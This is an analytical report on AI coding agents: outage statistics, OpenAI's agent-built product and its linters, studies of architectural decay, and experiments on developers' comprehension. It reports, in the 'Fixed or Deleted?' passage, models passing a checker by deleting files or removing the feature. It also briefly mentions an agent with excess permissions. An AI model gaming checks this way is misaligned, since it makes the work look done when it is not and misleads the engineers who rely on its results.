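The delay also makes it harder to blame AI or clear it. Code that an agent writes this spring could fail next winter, and the company would need records of who or what wrote each part to trace the failure to the agent. Breck-McKye (2026), in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, points out that companies such as Microsoft don't disclose whether AI helped build the systems that broke. Microsoft is in the best position to know what caused its outage, and its explanation is detailed enough to be credible, but outsiders can't check it.

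AI is indirectly linked to at least one of the outages. Researchers are using it to find security flaws, including a serious one in October in PHP, a language that powers a large share of the world's websites. Organisations then rush to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the National Security Agency's, had failed to restart after the PHP fixes. In this case AI increased the number of urgent changes, which get less review whether a person or an AI writes them.

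Woodruff worries about unreviewed AI code but concedes that nobody can trace a November outage to it. The argument is about the volume of changes. A tracker kept by The Control Plane lists 63 significant outages at four large cloud providers since 2020, and changes triggered the vast majority of them. If agents triple the number of changes and each is as safe as before, outages should roughly triple too. The worry is reasonable, but it is a forecast about AI-written code, and the November outages are not evidence for or against it.

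### Who counted the outages

In a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, 81% reported a production incident or outage "linked to" their use of AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, hired the research firm Coleman Parkes to run the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). LeadDev, the publication for engineering managers that ran Stokel-Walker's article, stated the result more strongly in October, reporting that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI code. An incident can be much smaller than an outage, and "linked to" is weaker than "because of".

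Other companies with a commercial interest got similar numbers. New Relic's figure was 82%. Qodo, which sells code review, reported 89% in *The AI Coding Paradox*, based on 500 US engineers and engineering leaders.

Large companies have many incidents, so a high percentage of them will almost inevitably have at least one involving AI-written code. Suppose a company has 20 production incidents in six months, and each has an 8% chance of involving AI-written code. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. In New Relic's survey, two thirds of the managers said AI wrote or substantially reworked between 51% and 75% of their weekly code. If AI-written code were involved in only 8% of incidents at such a company, it would have a better record than hand-written code. The real share could be far higher, but the 81% doesn't show whether it is.

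Retool, which sells a platform for building internal software, surveyed 307 technology and security leaders for *The State of AI Governance in 2026* (2026). It asked the narrower question of whether an AI-generated internal tool had caused a production incident. Only 19% said yes, and another 51% said not to their knowledge, but that they couldn't be certain.

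## A product with no hand-written code, and whether machine-checked rules can replace reading

The rule reported at Amazon depended on senior engineers reading what agents produced. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months of an OpenAI project, begun in late August 2025, that did not require anyone to read a change before it joined the main codebase. Codex wrote every line of the product, including the tests and documentation.

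The team started with an empty repository and five months later had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long, but nobody built a second version to check, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells Codex.

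At 300 lines an hour, the reading speed used earlier, a million lines take about 3,300 hours to read. Three engineers would each have had to read for about 50 hours a week for all five months, not counting code that the agents wrote and later replaced. So the team put its effort into the harness, which is everything around the model that steers and checks an agent, such as instructions, rules, tests and permissions.

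### Layers that a program enforces

The product's code is divided into business areas, such as app settings. Within each area, the team fixed six layers (Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI) and allowed dependencies between them in only one direction. In the usual form of this design, UI code can call a service but not the reverse. Functions that every area needs, including login, come in through a single interface called Providers.

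The team enforces these architecture rules with linters, programs that check source code for forbidden patterns. Codex wrote the linters, much as 1Password's agents helped write its analyser.

Suppose an agent is adding a reminder feature and needs to format a date. It finds a suitable function in the screen code and imports it into a service. The feature works and the tests pass, but the linter rejects the change because it makes a service depend on a screen. The team wrote repair instructions into the linter's error messages, so the agent might read that shared functions belong in a common package. It moves the function there and tries again without any person getting involved.

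Lopopolo writes that companies usually put off such strict layers until they have hundreds of engineers, but that a team using agents needs them early. The team left other choices open. For instance, it required Codex to check the format of incoming data where it enters the system, but let Codex choose how.

The Providers rule can stop business areas from importing the session code directly, which makes the program less likely to end up with a dozen slightly different identity checks. But an import rule detects only code that shouldn't be there, so it would have passed DryRun's games, where the identity check existed but nothing attached it to the live connection. Catching that requires testing every entry point, which Lopopolo doesn't mention.

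### Keeping the design where the agent can read it

An agent can't see a decision that engineers made in a meeting or a chat. The team first tried putting everything in one large instruction file, AGENTS.md. The file left less room for the task in the agent's working memory, and it went out of date because nobody maintained it. The team cut it to about 100 lines and used it as a table of contents for a folder of documents.

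The folder contains design documents marked as verified or unverified, plans with decision logs, a list of known shortcuts, and a grade for each business area and layer. Automated checks confirm that the documents link to each other correctly, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

These logs partly serve as decision records, short files that state a design choice, the alternatives and the reasons. But at OpenAI the agents also write the design history, and nobody has to confirm it, so the reasons it gives may be incomplete or made up afterwards.

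### What people still did

The engineers decided what to build, turned users' feedback into criteria that an agent could meet, and judged whether the result worked. When Codex struggled, they asked which tool, rule or document was missing and had Codex add it. They also turned review comments and bugs into written guidance. If the guidance didn't work, they turned it into a rule that a program could check.

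Agents did almost all the code review. Few checks could block a change, and when a test failed intermittently, the team often reran it instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo argues that mistakes are quick to fix when agents work this fast, while waiting holds up a lot of work, and he concedes that the same policy would be irresponsible at a lower pace. The policy also depends on mistakes being easy to undo. They often are in an internal product with hundreds of users, but 1Password's agent nearly lost customer data that a fix the next day couldn't have restored.

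Keeping the codebase tidy took human effort. Codex copied the patterns it found, including poor ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as simple rules and had background agents look for violations and propose repairs. Lopopolo says people can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how a fully agent-written system will hold together over years, or where human judgment adds most. He also warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment in tools. The account shows that a team can build a working product this way, but it gives no figures for bugs, outages or security flaws, so it doesn't show how reliable the product is.

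A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, calls OpenAI's write-up very interesting but doubts that a harness can capture everything experienced developers know. It argues that a good harness should direct people's attention to where it matters most and need not remove people from the process.

### How agents respond to a broken rule

OpenAI's method assumes that an agent will repair a violation properly once a program points it out. Wynter (2026) tested this in *Fixed or Deleted?* by planting 31 defects in 25 small pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most broke a project rule that can't be inferred from the code alone, such as a ban on data-storage code importing a web page's code. Three Claude models each worked on every pull request ten times, five with only an instruction to find and fix problems and five with a checker's report of where the violation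 was and what a repair should achieve.

| Model | Repaired without the checker's report | Repaired with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% |

A repair counted only if the code still compiled and the feature was still there. The report made a difference mainly for defects that broke unwritten rules. Without it, the models fixed nearly every defect that was visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. When a defect broke a rule about layers or required tests, the best model without the report fixed it in 19 of 45 attempts. A larger model didn't make up for the missing information, and the medium model with the report cost about a fifth as much per change as the largest one without it.

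Agents also sometimes satisfied the rule without repairing the code. In 44 of its 125 attempts without the report, Fable removed the defect by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added, or by undoing a rename, which also removed the feature. The checker normally warns an agent that deletes a new file, and Fable never deleted one with the warning on. With the warning off, Fable did so in 17 of 125 attempts and Sonnet in 29. A team that counts only remaining violations would record all of these attempts as successes.

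Wynter's company sells the checker, and the experiment's design favored it because the checker could detect all 31 planted defects. Nine free tools together found only eight, but Wynter ran them with their standard settings, so they lacked the projects' own rules. The study is good evidence that agents can repair a violation once a program has located it, but much weaker evidence of how many violations a checker would find in ordinary work.

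### Written rules that the code already breaks

A program can check a rule only after someone has stated it precisely, and many rules are hard to state that way. *ContextCov* (2026), a tool that turns the rules in agents' instruction files into automatic checks, separates rules a program can verify from those that need judgment about what code is for. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, general-purpose functions belong in a bottom layer called base. An agent that needs a function for tidying up file paths may put it next to the code that calls it, several layers up. A program can check which layer a file is in and what it imports, but deciding whether a function is general-purpose takes judgment. ContextCov's architectural checks are sometimes wrong, so they produce warnings and don't block the change.

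Ghimire and Damian measured how well the instruction files match the code in 3,346 open-source projects. They checked two kinds of statement, the first of which gives the location of code, such as "API handlers live in this folder". They estimate that 2.2% of the 41,090 location statements were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the projects' README files. When code moved and left a statement out of date, developers or their agents corrected it 61% of the time, mostly in the same commit.

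The second kind says which code may import which, and the files were much less reliable on these rules. An import checker could test only about half of the sentences that stated one, which gave the 184 testable rules mentioned earlier. Existing code already broke 33 of them when they were written, and in 26 of those cases all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One project told agents not to use Go's standard JSON library in business code, which already imported it 107 times and still had the same number of imports months later.

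Many of these rules probably describe the design a team is moving towards. A colleague would know that a migration is under way, but an agent has only what the project has written down. Ghimire and Damian suggest writing down the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The list of exceptions would also help a team that wants a program to enforce the rule. Without it, old code would fail the check on the first day, and the team would be tempted to switch the check off.

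After the rules were in place, 7,480 commits touched the code they covered, and only 14 added a confirmed violation. Agents had helped with five of those 14. The violation rate was 0.29% for agent-assisted commits and 0.16% for the others, but a gap based on 14 cases could easily be due to chance. Ghimire and Damian estimate that they would need about seven times as many commits to tell.

### Whether structure holds up

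OpenAI's project is too young to answer Lopopolo's question about the long run, but researchers have measured how a codebase's structure changes after its developers start using agents. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, followed 151 open-source Java projects for up to 13 months each. The developers of 74 projects had visibly adopted an agent such as Claude Code, and the other 77 were similar projects whose developers hadn't. Comparing changes in the two groups over the same months helps separate the effect of agents from general trends.

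Every month, a program counted four structural faults in each project:

- groups of packages or classes that depend on each other in a circle
- packages that depend on less stable ones
- components that too many others use and that themselves use too many others
- packages that have grown far too large

The number of faults per thousand lines fell by 6.7% in the projects that adopted agents. That looks like an improvement in the architecture, but the number of faults hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82, where a value this high means the change could easily be chance). The projects simply had 12.8% more code than they would otherwise have had. An invented project with 100 faults shows how this works:

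| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 50,000 | 56,400 |
| Structural faults | 100 | 101 |
| Faults per 1,000 lines | 2.00 | 1.79 |

The rate has fallen by about 10%, even though nobody has repaired anything and the project has one more fault than before. The published fall is smaller because Larsen and Moghaddam add 1 to every rate before comparing, so that projects with no faults stay in the calculation. Here that gives 3.00 and 2.79, a fall of 7%. When they did not add 1, they found a fall of 13%.

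The result is reassuring, since the new code brought few new faults of these four kinds. But the true change in the number of faults could be anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, and a rise of 11% would nearly match the growth in code. The study also covers only the first six months after adoption, in established projects whose structure people had already set.

An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), found more damage. It compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't. Developers on the Cursor projects added far more code in the first two months, but that gain then disappeared. The increases in code-analysis warnings (30%) and complexity (42%) lasted. Complexity here measures how hard code is to follow, for example because of nested conditions.

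Much of this increase came from the projects getting bigger. Once He and colleagues accounted for size, the effect on warnings disappeared, but code in the Cursor projects was still about 9% more complex. They also estimate that complexity slows later work, so a team may later lose some of its early speed.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A function can become a tangle of conditions without importing anything new, and the Java study wouldn't count that as a fault. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them, though they haven't tested this. The studies also cover different programming languages and periods. The Cursor projects adopted the tool between January 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much weaker.

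Both studies looked mostly at projects that people had started. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) had agents build 20 applications from scratch, in five series that each added features over four stages. They call code volume a "near-perfect predictor" of architectural decay, reporting a correlation of 0.94 between lines of code and the number of architectural faults.

That is much weaker evidence of decay than it sounds. If every application had exactly two faults per thousand lines, a 1,000-line program would have two and a 5,000-line program would have ten. Size and fault count would correlate perfectly, though neither program would be worse built. To show decay, Zhu and colleagues needed to show that larger applications had more faults per line, but this result doesn't include that figure. They also didn't compare the applications with handwritten ones, and they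 used a single model in a single system, MetaGPT, which assigns roles such as architect and engineer to different agents.

Zhu and colleagues report that agents split the code into tidy files, as the prompts asked, but scattered related functions among them, a fault they call a "modular mirage". Such a program could still pass a rule that limits file size or checks import directions.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) comes closer to the long-term question by making agents extend their own code repeatedly. A measure of structural decay rose in 77% of the runs and was about twice as high in the agents' code as in 473 Python projects. Better prompts cut initial decay by up to 62%, but the code still got worse with each extension. This matches what Lopopolo's team saw before it automated its Friday cleanup. None of these studies tested agents under enforced layers and regular repairs, so OpenAI's claim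 that these keep the structure sound rests on its own experience.

### Can code become disposable?

If programs can enforce a design and agents can rewrite the code at will, people might not need to care about the code itself. Chad Fowler (not Martin Fowler, who wrote *Who Needs an Architect?*) develops this idea in The Phoenix Architecture's *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code* (2026). He argues that some decisions used to be hard to change because the rest of the system depended on their meaning, and others only because rewriting the code took a lot of work. As agents make rewriting easy, the choice of web framework may stop being architectural, but the decision about who may change an accounting ledger remains architectural.

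To tell architectural decisions from other ones, Chad Fowler imagines rebuilding the whole system from scratch and asks which differences he would mind. By that test, the choice between sessions and signed tokens is still architectural, because an agent could probably rewrite the billing service's login code in an afternoon, but not the partner software and mobile apps that depend on it. The team should write such decisions down outside the code, ideally as rules that a program can check.

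In his example, a company forbids its payments code to write directly to the ledger. An agent fixing a timing bug in refunds finds that a direct write would solve it. The tests pass and the code gets simpler, but the rule blocks the change, so the agent has to go through the accounting interface. Without the rule, a reviewer might well have approved such a neat fix. Chad Fowler points out that the effort of changing a large system used to protect boundaries like this by accident, and an agent can now remove one in seconds.

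Rules can also remain in force after the reasons for them are gone. He cites an experiment in which agents tended to follow a written coding standard over the existing code, even when the standard was the worse choice. In Sun and colleagues' tests, agents often copied nearby insecure code, so mistakes in either the standard or the code need correcting. He recommends recording who set each rule, why, and who may change it. Then, if the company reorganises its accounting in five years, someone will know whether the ledger rule can be removed.

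Oren Eini, who reviews code for a project more than fifteen years old with over a million lines, disagrees about replacing code. In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, he argues that people have reviewed old code and users have tested it in practice, which isn't true of a fresh version. Users also come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised them, such as the order of items in a reply. An agent that rewrites the code from its specification can change that behaviour without breaking any stated rule.

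SkyWalking's new engine is evidence for Eini's argument. The project compared it with the old one on more than a thousand rules, but the new engine still joined 400 and 700 into 400700 in a case the comparison didn't cover. Even so, the project replaced its engine successfully, fixed the faults as they came up and gained a lot of speed. Eini's argument is a good reason to replace code seldom and carefully, but a weaker reason never to replace it.

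In *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, Eini says that nobody can meaningfully maintain 30,000 lines of dense AI code a day. In his view, the codebase has by then "escaped human comprehension" and the team has lost. He also opposes having agents review other agents' work on critical systems, and blames that practice for production failures at Amazon. Published accounts of Amazon's outages don't support that claim. In those accounts, Kiro had permissions it shouldn't have had, and an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool.

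His better argument against AI review is that somebody still has to specify exactly what the system should do, such as which invoices support staff may open. OpenAI's engineers did much of this through acceptance criteria and rules, so the agents weren't left to supervise each other on their own.

Chad Fowler and Eini agree on more than their positions suggest. Both think clear boundaries matter more with agents, neither expects anyone to remember every line, and both want people to read the code for now. Chad Fowler concedes that no program can reliably judge whether an abstraction is good or whether the next ten changes will be easier. He describes a company, HumanLayer, that tried to run development with almost no human involvement. After several serious failures, its team reportedly found it easier to rebuild parts of the system by hand than to recover from what the agents had produced.

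Chad Fowler and Eini differ on whether people will always need to read the code. Fowler expects people to have less and less of a design to check themselves as teams turn more of it into rules. The evidence supports him for rules that a team already knows and can state precisely, like the import bans in Wynter's tests, where a program catches violations that the agents usually missed by themselves. For everything else, it supports Eini. Varda knew the redirect rule, but nobody had written a test for it, and the unguarded live connection broke a rule that no one had thought to state.

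Reading code also helps people discover which rules are missing. OpenAI's engineers could write good rules partly because they spent every Friday looking at what the agents got wrong. If a team stops reading code, its existing rules will keep working, but it will have fewer chances to notice that it needs a new one.

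## What developers understand of systems that agents build

People who read and change a program learn things about it that they never write down. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur considered this knowledge the main product of programming. In a 1985 essay, *Programming as Theory Building*, he argued that programmers build a theory of a program as they write it, and that the design exists in that theory. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program deals with in the real world, justify its form, and see how to fit in a change that nobody foresaw. The code and documents can't fully convey this understanding.

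Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group took it over to support a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. In several important cases, it still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity and ignored what its structure already offered, even though the documents discussed those features. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the structure.

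Naur's example supports the claim that good documents don't quickly give newcomers the judgment of the people who built the system. He went further and concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that documents alone cannot revive it. That conclusion is too strong, because teams do inherit systems whose builders have left, and learn to run them by reading, changing and breaking them.

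When an engineer writes the billing service's login code, at least one person understands how it works and why it was designed that way, but perhaps nobody does when an agent writes it from a one-line prompt. Much depends on what the person prompting the agent already knew. Varda could see that a reused hash defeated Cloudflare's encryption scheme because he understood the scheme before Claude wrote any of the code.

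### Debt in code, people and records

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) builds on Naur's idea. Storey, a software engineering researcher, taught a course in which student teams built products over a semester. By the eighth week, one team could hardly change anything without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

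Developers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Storey adds cognitive debt, the loss of a team's shared understanding, and intent debt, the lack of written goals, limits and reasons. In the billing example, they might look like this:

| Kind of debt | Where it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | Two copies of the identity check, which somebody has to keep the same |
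| Cognitive | People | Nobody on the team can say how long a stolen token keeps working |
| Intent | Records | No file gives the reason for choosing tokens over the shop's sessions |

An agent could merge the two identity checks in minutes, and Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt in general. The other two kinds of debt, developers' lack of understanding and missing records of the reasons for a design, may grow at the same time, and each makes the other worse. New team members can't understand a system accurately without knowing the reasons behind it, and people who don't understand a design can't write down the reasons for it.

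In Storey's view, a team's members need to understand enough between them to change the system safely, but no one person has to understand all of it. Before AI, developers already used libraries and copied code from websites without fully understanding them. Storey is concerned that the gap in understanding now grows faster and is harder to notice.

The proposed cause is that developers can accept finished code without the effort of writing it, and that effort gives even a careless programmer a partial understanding of how the code works. Several recent experiments have tested this on individuals.

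### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, though everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

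The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they check an agent's work. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them where the library goes wrong.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
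|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

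The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well as the average developer without AI. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway. But the table suggests that how people use an assistant affects their understanding at least as much as whether they use one.

### Finding errors in one's own code

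*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people understood the particular code they had just produced, whereas a quiz about a library measures general skill. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one small Java program by hand and another with an AI chat, and read only the description of a third program. Each program was a single method, such as one that calculates an invoice.

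Once a participant's programs passed the tests, the experimenter secretly planted four errors in each, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one. The participants then searched both programs for errors, along with a finished version of the third program, which contained five errors. Each person worked under all three experimental conditions, so differences in skill between people mattered less.

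| Code | Errors found | Average search time | Finds that participants put down to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59.3% |
| Written with the AI chat | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | not applicable |

Oertel and colleagues report that people found 11% more errors in their own code (a ratio of 88.5 to 80), or about one extra error for every three programs with four errors each. They also took 20% less time to search their own code.

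Writing by hand took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average, compared with 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chat. The AI therefore saved ten minutes of writing and added half a minute to the later search. That is a large net saving, but it leaves out the errors that people missed, which can take far more than ten minutes to deal with in a live system.

The participants apparently didn't spend any of the saved time on extra checking. The recordings show about the same checks in both conditions, with 25 people running the test suite on handwritten code and 27 on AI-assisted code. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

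The last column of the table suggests that the experiment may have measured what developers remembered after half an hour rather than what they understood. A developer who comes back after six months will have forgotten much of either version, so part of the gap could disappear with time.

### Agents, chatbots and existing code

Participants in both of these experiments used a chat interface, whereas *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits files. In that study, 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses, half of them with the agent. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave them snippets of at most five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Nobody told the students that they would be questioned afterwards.

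The students who used an agent finished faster and built more accurate websites, but understood them much less. When they answered questions about their own code from memory, they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers usually call a large effect. This happened even though the agent summarised its work and let them review each change.

The gap appeared in three of the four types of question, including those about which functions the code contained and what a snippet was for. It did not appear in questions about what would happen if a snippet changed. That makes the result weaker evidence about maintenance, which consists largely of predicting the effects of changes. However, each student answered at most three questions of this type.

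Balepur and colleagues then had everyone add three small features with help only from the chatbot. The agent group started with better websites but had little advantage over the chatbot group. After adjusting for the quality of the starting websites, the agent group did worse, so poorer understanding seems to have offset much of the benefit of better code.

Students with strong and weak backgrounds produced about equally accurate websites with the agent, but the stronger students still understood theirs better. Judging only the finished websites wouldn't have revealed which students could maintain them.

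*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) came closest to ordinary production work by using an existing application of about 3,800 lines. Fifteen graduate students added one feature without AI and then a similar one with GitHub Copilot. They worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but their scores on questions about the codebase showed no statistically significant improvement (p = 0.59).

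All 15 students used Copilot in the second round, when they already knew the codebase a little. That familiarity should have raised their scores, so the lack of change may hide a negative effect of Copilot. With so few participants, though, the experiment couldn't have detected a moderate effect in either direction. The clearer finding is that students with better scores went back to look at their newly written code 4.7 times as often as the others.

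*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) also found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI, in a study of 21 participants. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, people who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned to a new task.

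### From small tasks to whole systems

These results suggest that people do lose understanding, and that the loss is concentrated among those who hand over most of the thinking. They don't show how large the loss is in a production system, because the tasks took minutes or an hour and participants answered questions straight afterwards. In two of the experiments, most participants were students. None of the researchers tested whether a team still understood its whole architecture after months of work with agents.

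The quiz questions were also more about code than design. Knowing which functions a file contains is different from knowing that the mobile app depends on a token's format. A developer could pass the quizzes without knowing why the service exists. It is also possible to fail them and still understand the architecture well, which is what the practitioner who supervises through designs and requirements hopes to do.

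It isn't clear whether better tools would improve or worsen these results. Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a modest model that they ran on their own computers to protect participants' data. On one of the three tasks, it never succeeded on the first attempt from the description alone. Participants had to find out what was wrong, which may have taught them something. They might learn less from a stronger model that needs no correcting, or its code might be closer to what they expect and easier to follow.

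Comparing AI-written code with a person's own code also exaggerates what a team loses. Developers on a large system mostly work on code that other people wrote. Someone who takes over the billing code two years later will find it unfamiliar whether a departed colleague or an agent wrote it. Oertel and colleagues' participants understood the AI-assisted code considerably better than code they had never seen, so prompting and checking taught them something.

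The main difference between maintaining an agent's code and a colleague's is that a maintainer can often ask the colleague about it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who points out that an engineer who leaves still has memories, notes and old messages, whereas the knowledge built up in an AI session is gone when the session ends, with "no forwarding address". A new session can read the code and suggest a reason for a design choice, but it has no memory of the choice being made.

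### How understanding slips away at work

Tavantzis and colleagues analysed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, mostly practitioners' articles. They searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mainly found people who were already worried. Their review is useful for learning how teams lose understanding of the systems that agents build, but not how often this happens.

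Developers often begin to lose their understanding of a system when they accept a plausible answer. Generated code tends to be tidy, and reviewers check it less carefully. One practitioner describes opening a polished AI-assisted pull request and thinking, "This seems fine." Storey describes adopting an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny as "cognitive surrender", a term she takes from the researchers Shaw and Nave. They found that cognitive surrender makes people more confident even when the AI is wrong, which would explain why teams overestimate how well they know their systems.

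Developers also spend less time working on the problem themselves. Some notice that they paste error messages into a chat without first guessing at a cause. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports that in 12 of 13 junior developers' accounts, AI had replaced questions to senior colleagues about how to implement something or which library to choose. Juniors still asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture. Those are the right questions to keep asking, but a choice of library can be architectural too, and the senior engineer no longer hears about it.

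Approval of agents' code becomes routine. Practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review say code reviews used to be conversations and now only confirm that the code works. They admit to "approving diffs you haven't fully read" (a diff is the list of changed lines). *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 interviews and a survey of 80 people who build coding agents. One interviewee says a week's changes have grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and adds, "There is really no way to read it. People have started to give up."

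At that volume, a reviewer can't fix the problem by trying harder, as the hours in the Amazon example showed. Lyu and colleagues also found that developers often know the risk they are taking. One says, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", but feels forced to carry on. Teaching such developers about cognitive debt wouldn't help much unless their managers also gave them time to read the code.

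When developers don't understand a system, the problems appear later, typically during an incident. As an illustration rather than a measurement, one practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does.

Some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed think the worry will pass. One compares agents to compilers. Programmers distrusted compilers at first and checked the machine code they produced, but most eventually stopped reading it. The comparison works for code whose behaviour somebody has specified completely. A programmer who ignores machine code can still read the source, which determines what the program does. A request such as "Add login to the billing service" doesn't determine whether billing accepts tokens, so that choice may be stated exactly only in code that nobody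 reads.

When something breaks, other developers ask the AI to diagnose and repair it, then run the old tests. Only 53.9% of the survey's respondents rated this as effective, even though they build such agents for a living. More of them, 67.1%, favoured keeping good specifications and tests so that an agent can rebuild the code, which is close to Chad Fowler's idea. People would still have to understand the specifications.

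### Smaller changes and written reasons

Tavantzis and colleagues collected several remedies that practitioners propose, but nobody has tested them in working teams. The experiments offer some indirect evidence of whether they work.

A common proposal is to limit pull requests to what one person can review in a sitting. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes automatically by sending the next prompt. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, and still scored below the chatbot group's average. Small steps probably help understanding, but not as much as writing the code.

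Limiting the size of each change does not reduce the total number of lines to read. A reviewer can also understand each piece without seeing how the pieces combine, which is how the unguarded live connection in DryRun's games became a problem. Teams that limit the size of changes therefore also need someone to look at the whole system occasionally.

Writing decisions down addresses intent debt more directly. Storey recommends recording the reasons when the team makes the decision, because they may be impossible to recover later. For the billing service, a few lines would be enough to record that the team chose tokens so that billing could run without access to the session store, and accepted that a stolen token would work for up to an hour. A developer who later has to block stolen accounts immediately would then know the reasons for the design they were changing.

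Agents may be making it more common for developers to write down what they know. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. They described writing down knowledge they used to keep in their heads, because the AI needed it as context. They also reported learning new skills with AI, and 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach. These are developers' own impressions, at a company that sells AI coding tools, but they suggest that working with agents can add to understanding as well as reduce it.

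In Naur's compiler example, the group that took over the compiler had extensive design documents and still missed what was in them. Written reasons help people who are already trying to build a theory of the system, but can't replace that effort. There is no direct evidence yet on whether access to the reasons behind AI-written code helps developers understand it, and Tavantzis and colleagues call for experiments to test this.

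### Having to explain a change

The most promising proposal is that nobody merges a change until a person can explain it. Some practitioners want the author to describe how the code can fail and why they chose their approach. Another wants at least one person to fully understand every AI-written change before it goes live. One has configured an agent to quiz the developer and refuse to commit the code until the answers are good enough.

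The best evidence that people learn more when they expect to be questioned comes from outside programming. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by the psychologist Grinschgl and others in which people who let a device remember things for them did worse on a surprise memory test. When participants knew about the test in advance, the loss almost vanished, even though they still had to use the device. Balepur and colleagues didn't announce their questions, and Oertel and colleagues concealed theirs. Both studies may therefore have measured how little people learn from AI-written code when they don't expect questions about it. Developers might learn more with the same tools if their team always asked them about the code.

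Asking developers questions about code also reveals things that their own sense of how well they understand it doesn't. In interviews by Oertel and colleagues, 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of handwritten and AI-assisted code the same, although on average people found fewer errors in the AI-assisted code.

The questions have to be about reasons. An author can answer "What does this function do?" by paraphrasing the code, but has to think about the rest of the system to answer "What happens to a logged-in customer during the switch?" or "What would break if we removed this check?" If the author can't explain something, Tavantzis and colleagues recommend resolving that gap before merging instead of rejecting the change outright. They also warn companies not to use the answers to rate individuals. If a poor answer harms someone's career, people will learn to hide what they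 don't know.

Developers can avoid explaining a system themselves by having the agent write the explanation. Storey warns against this because it gives the appearance of understanding and makes cognitive debt harder to detect. A practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review accepts such explanations as a starting point but not as "a substitute for the team deciding what it believes".

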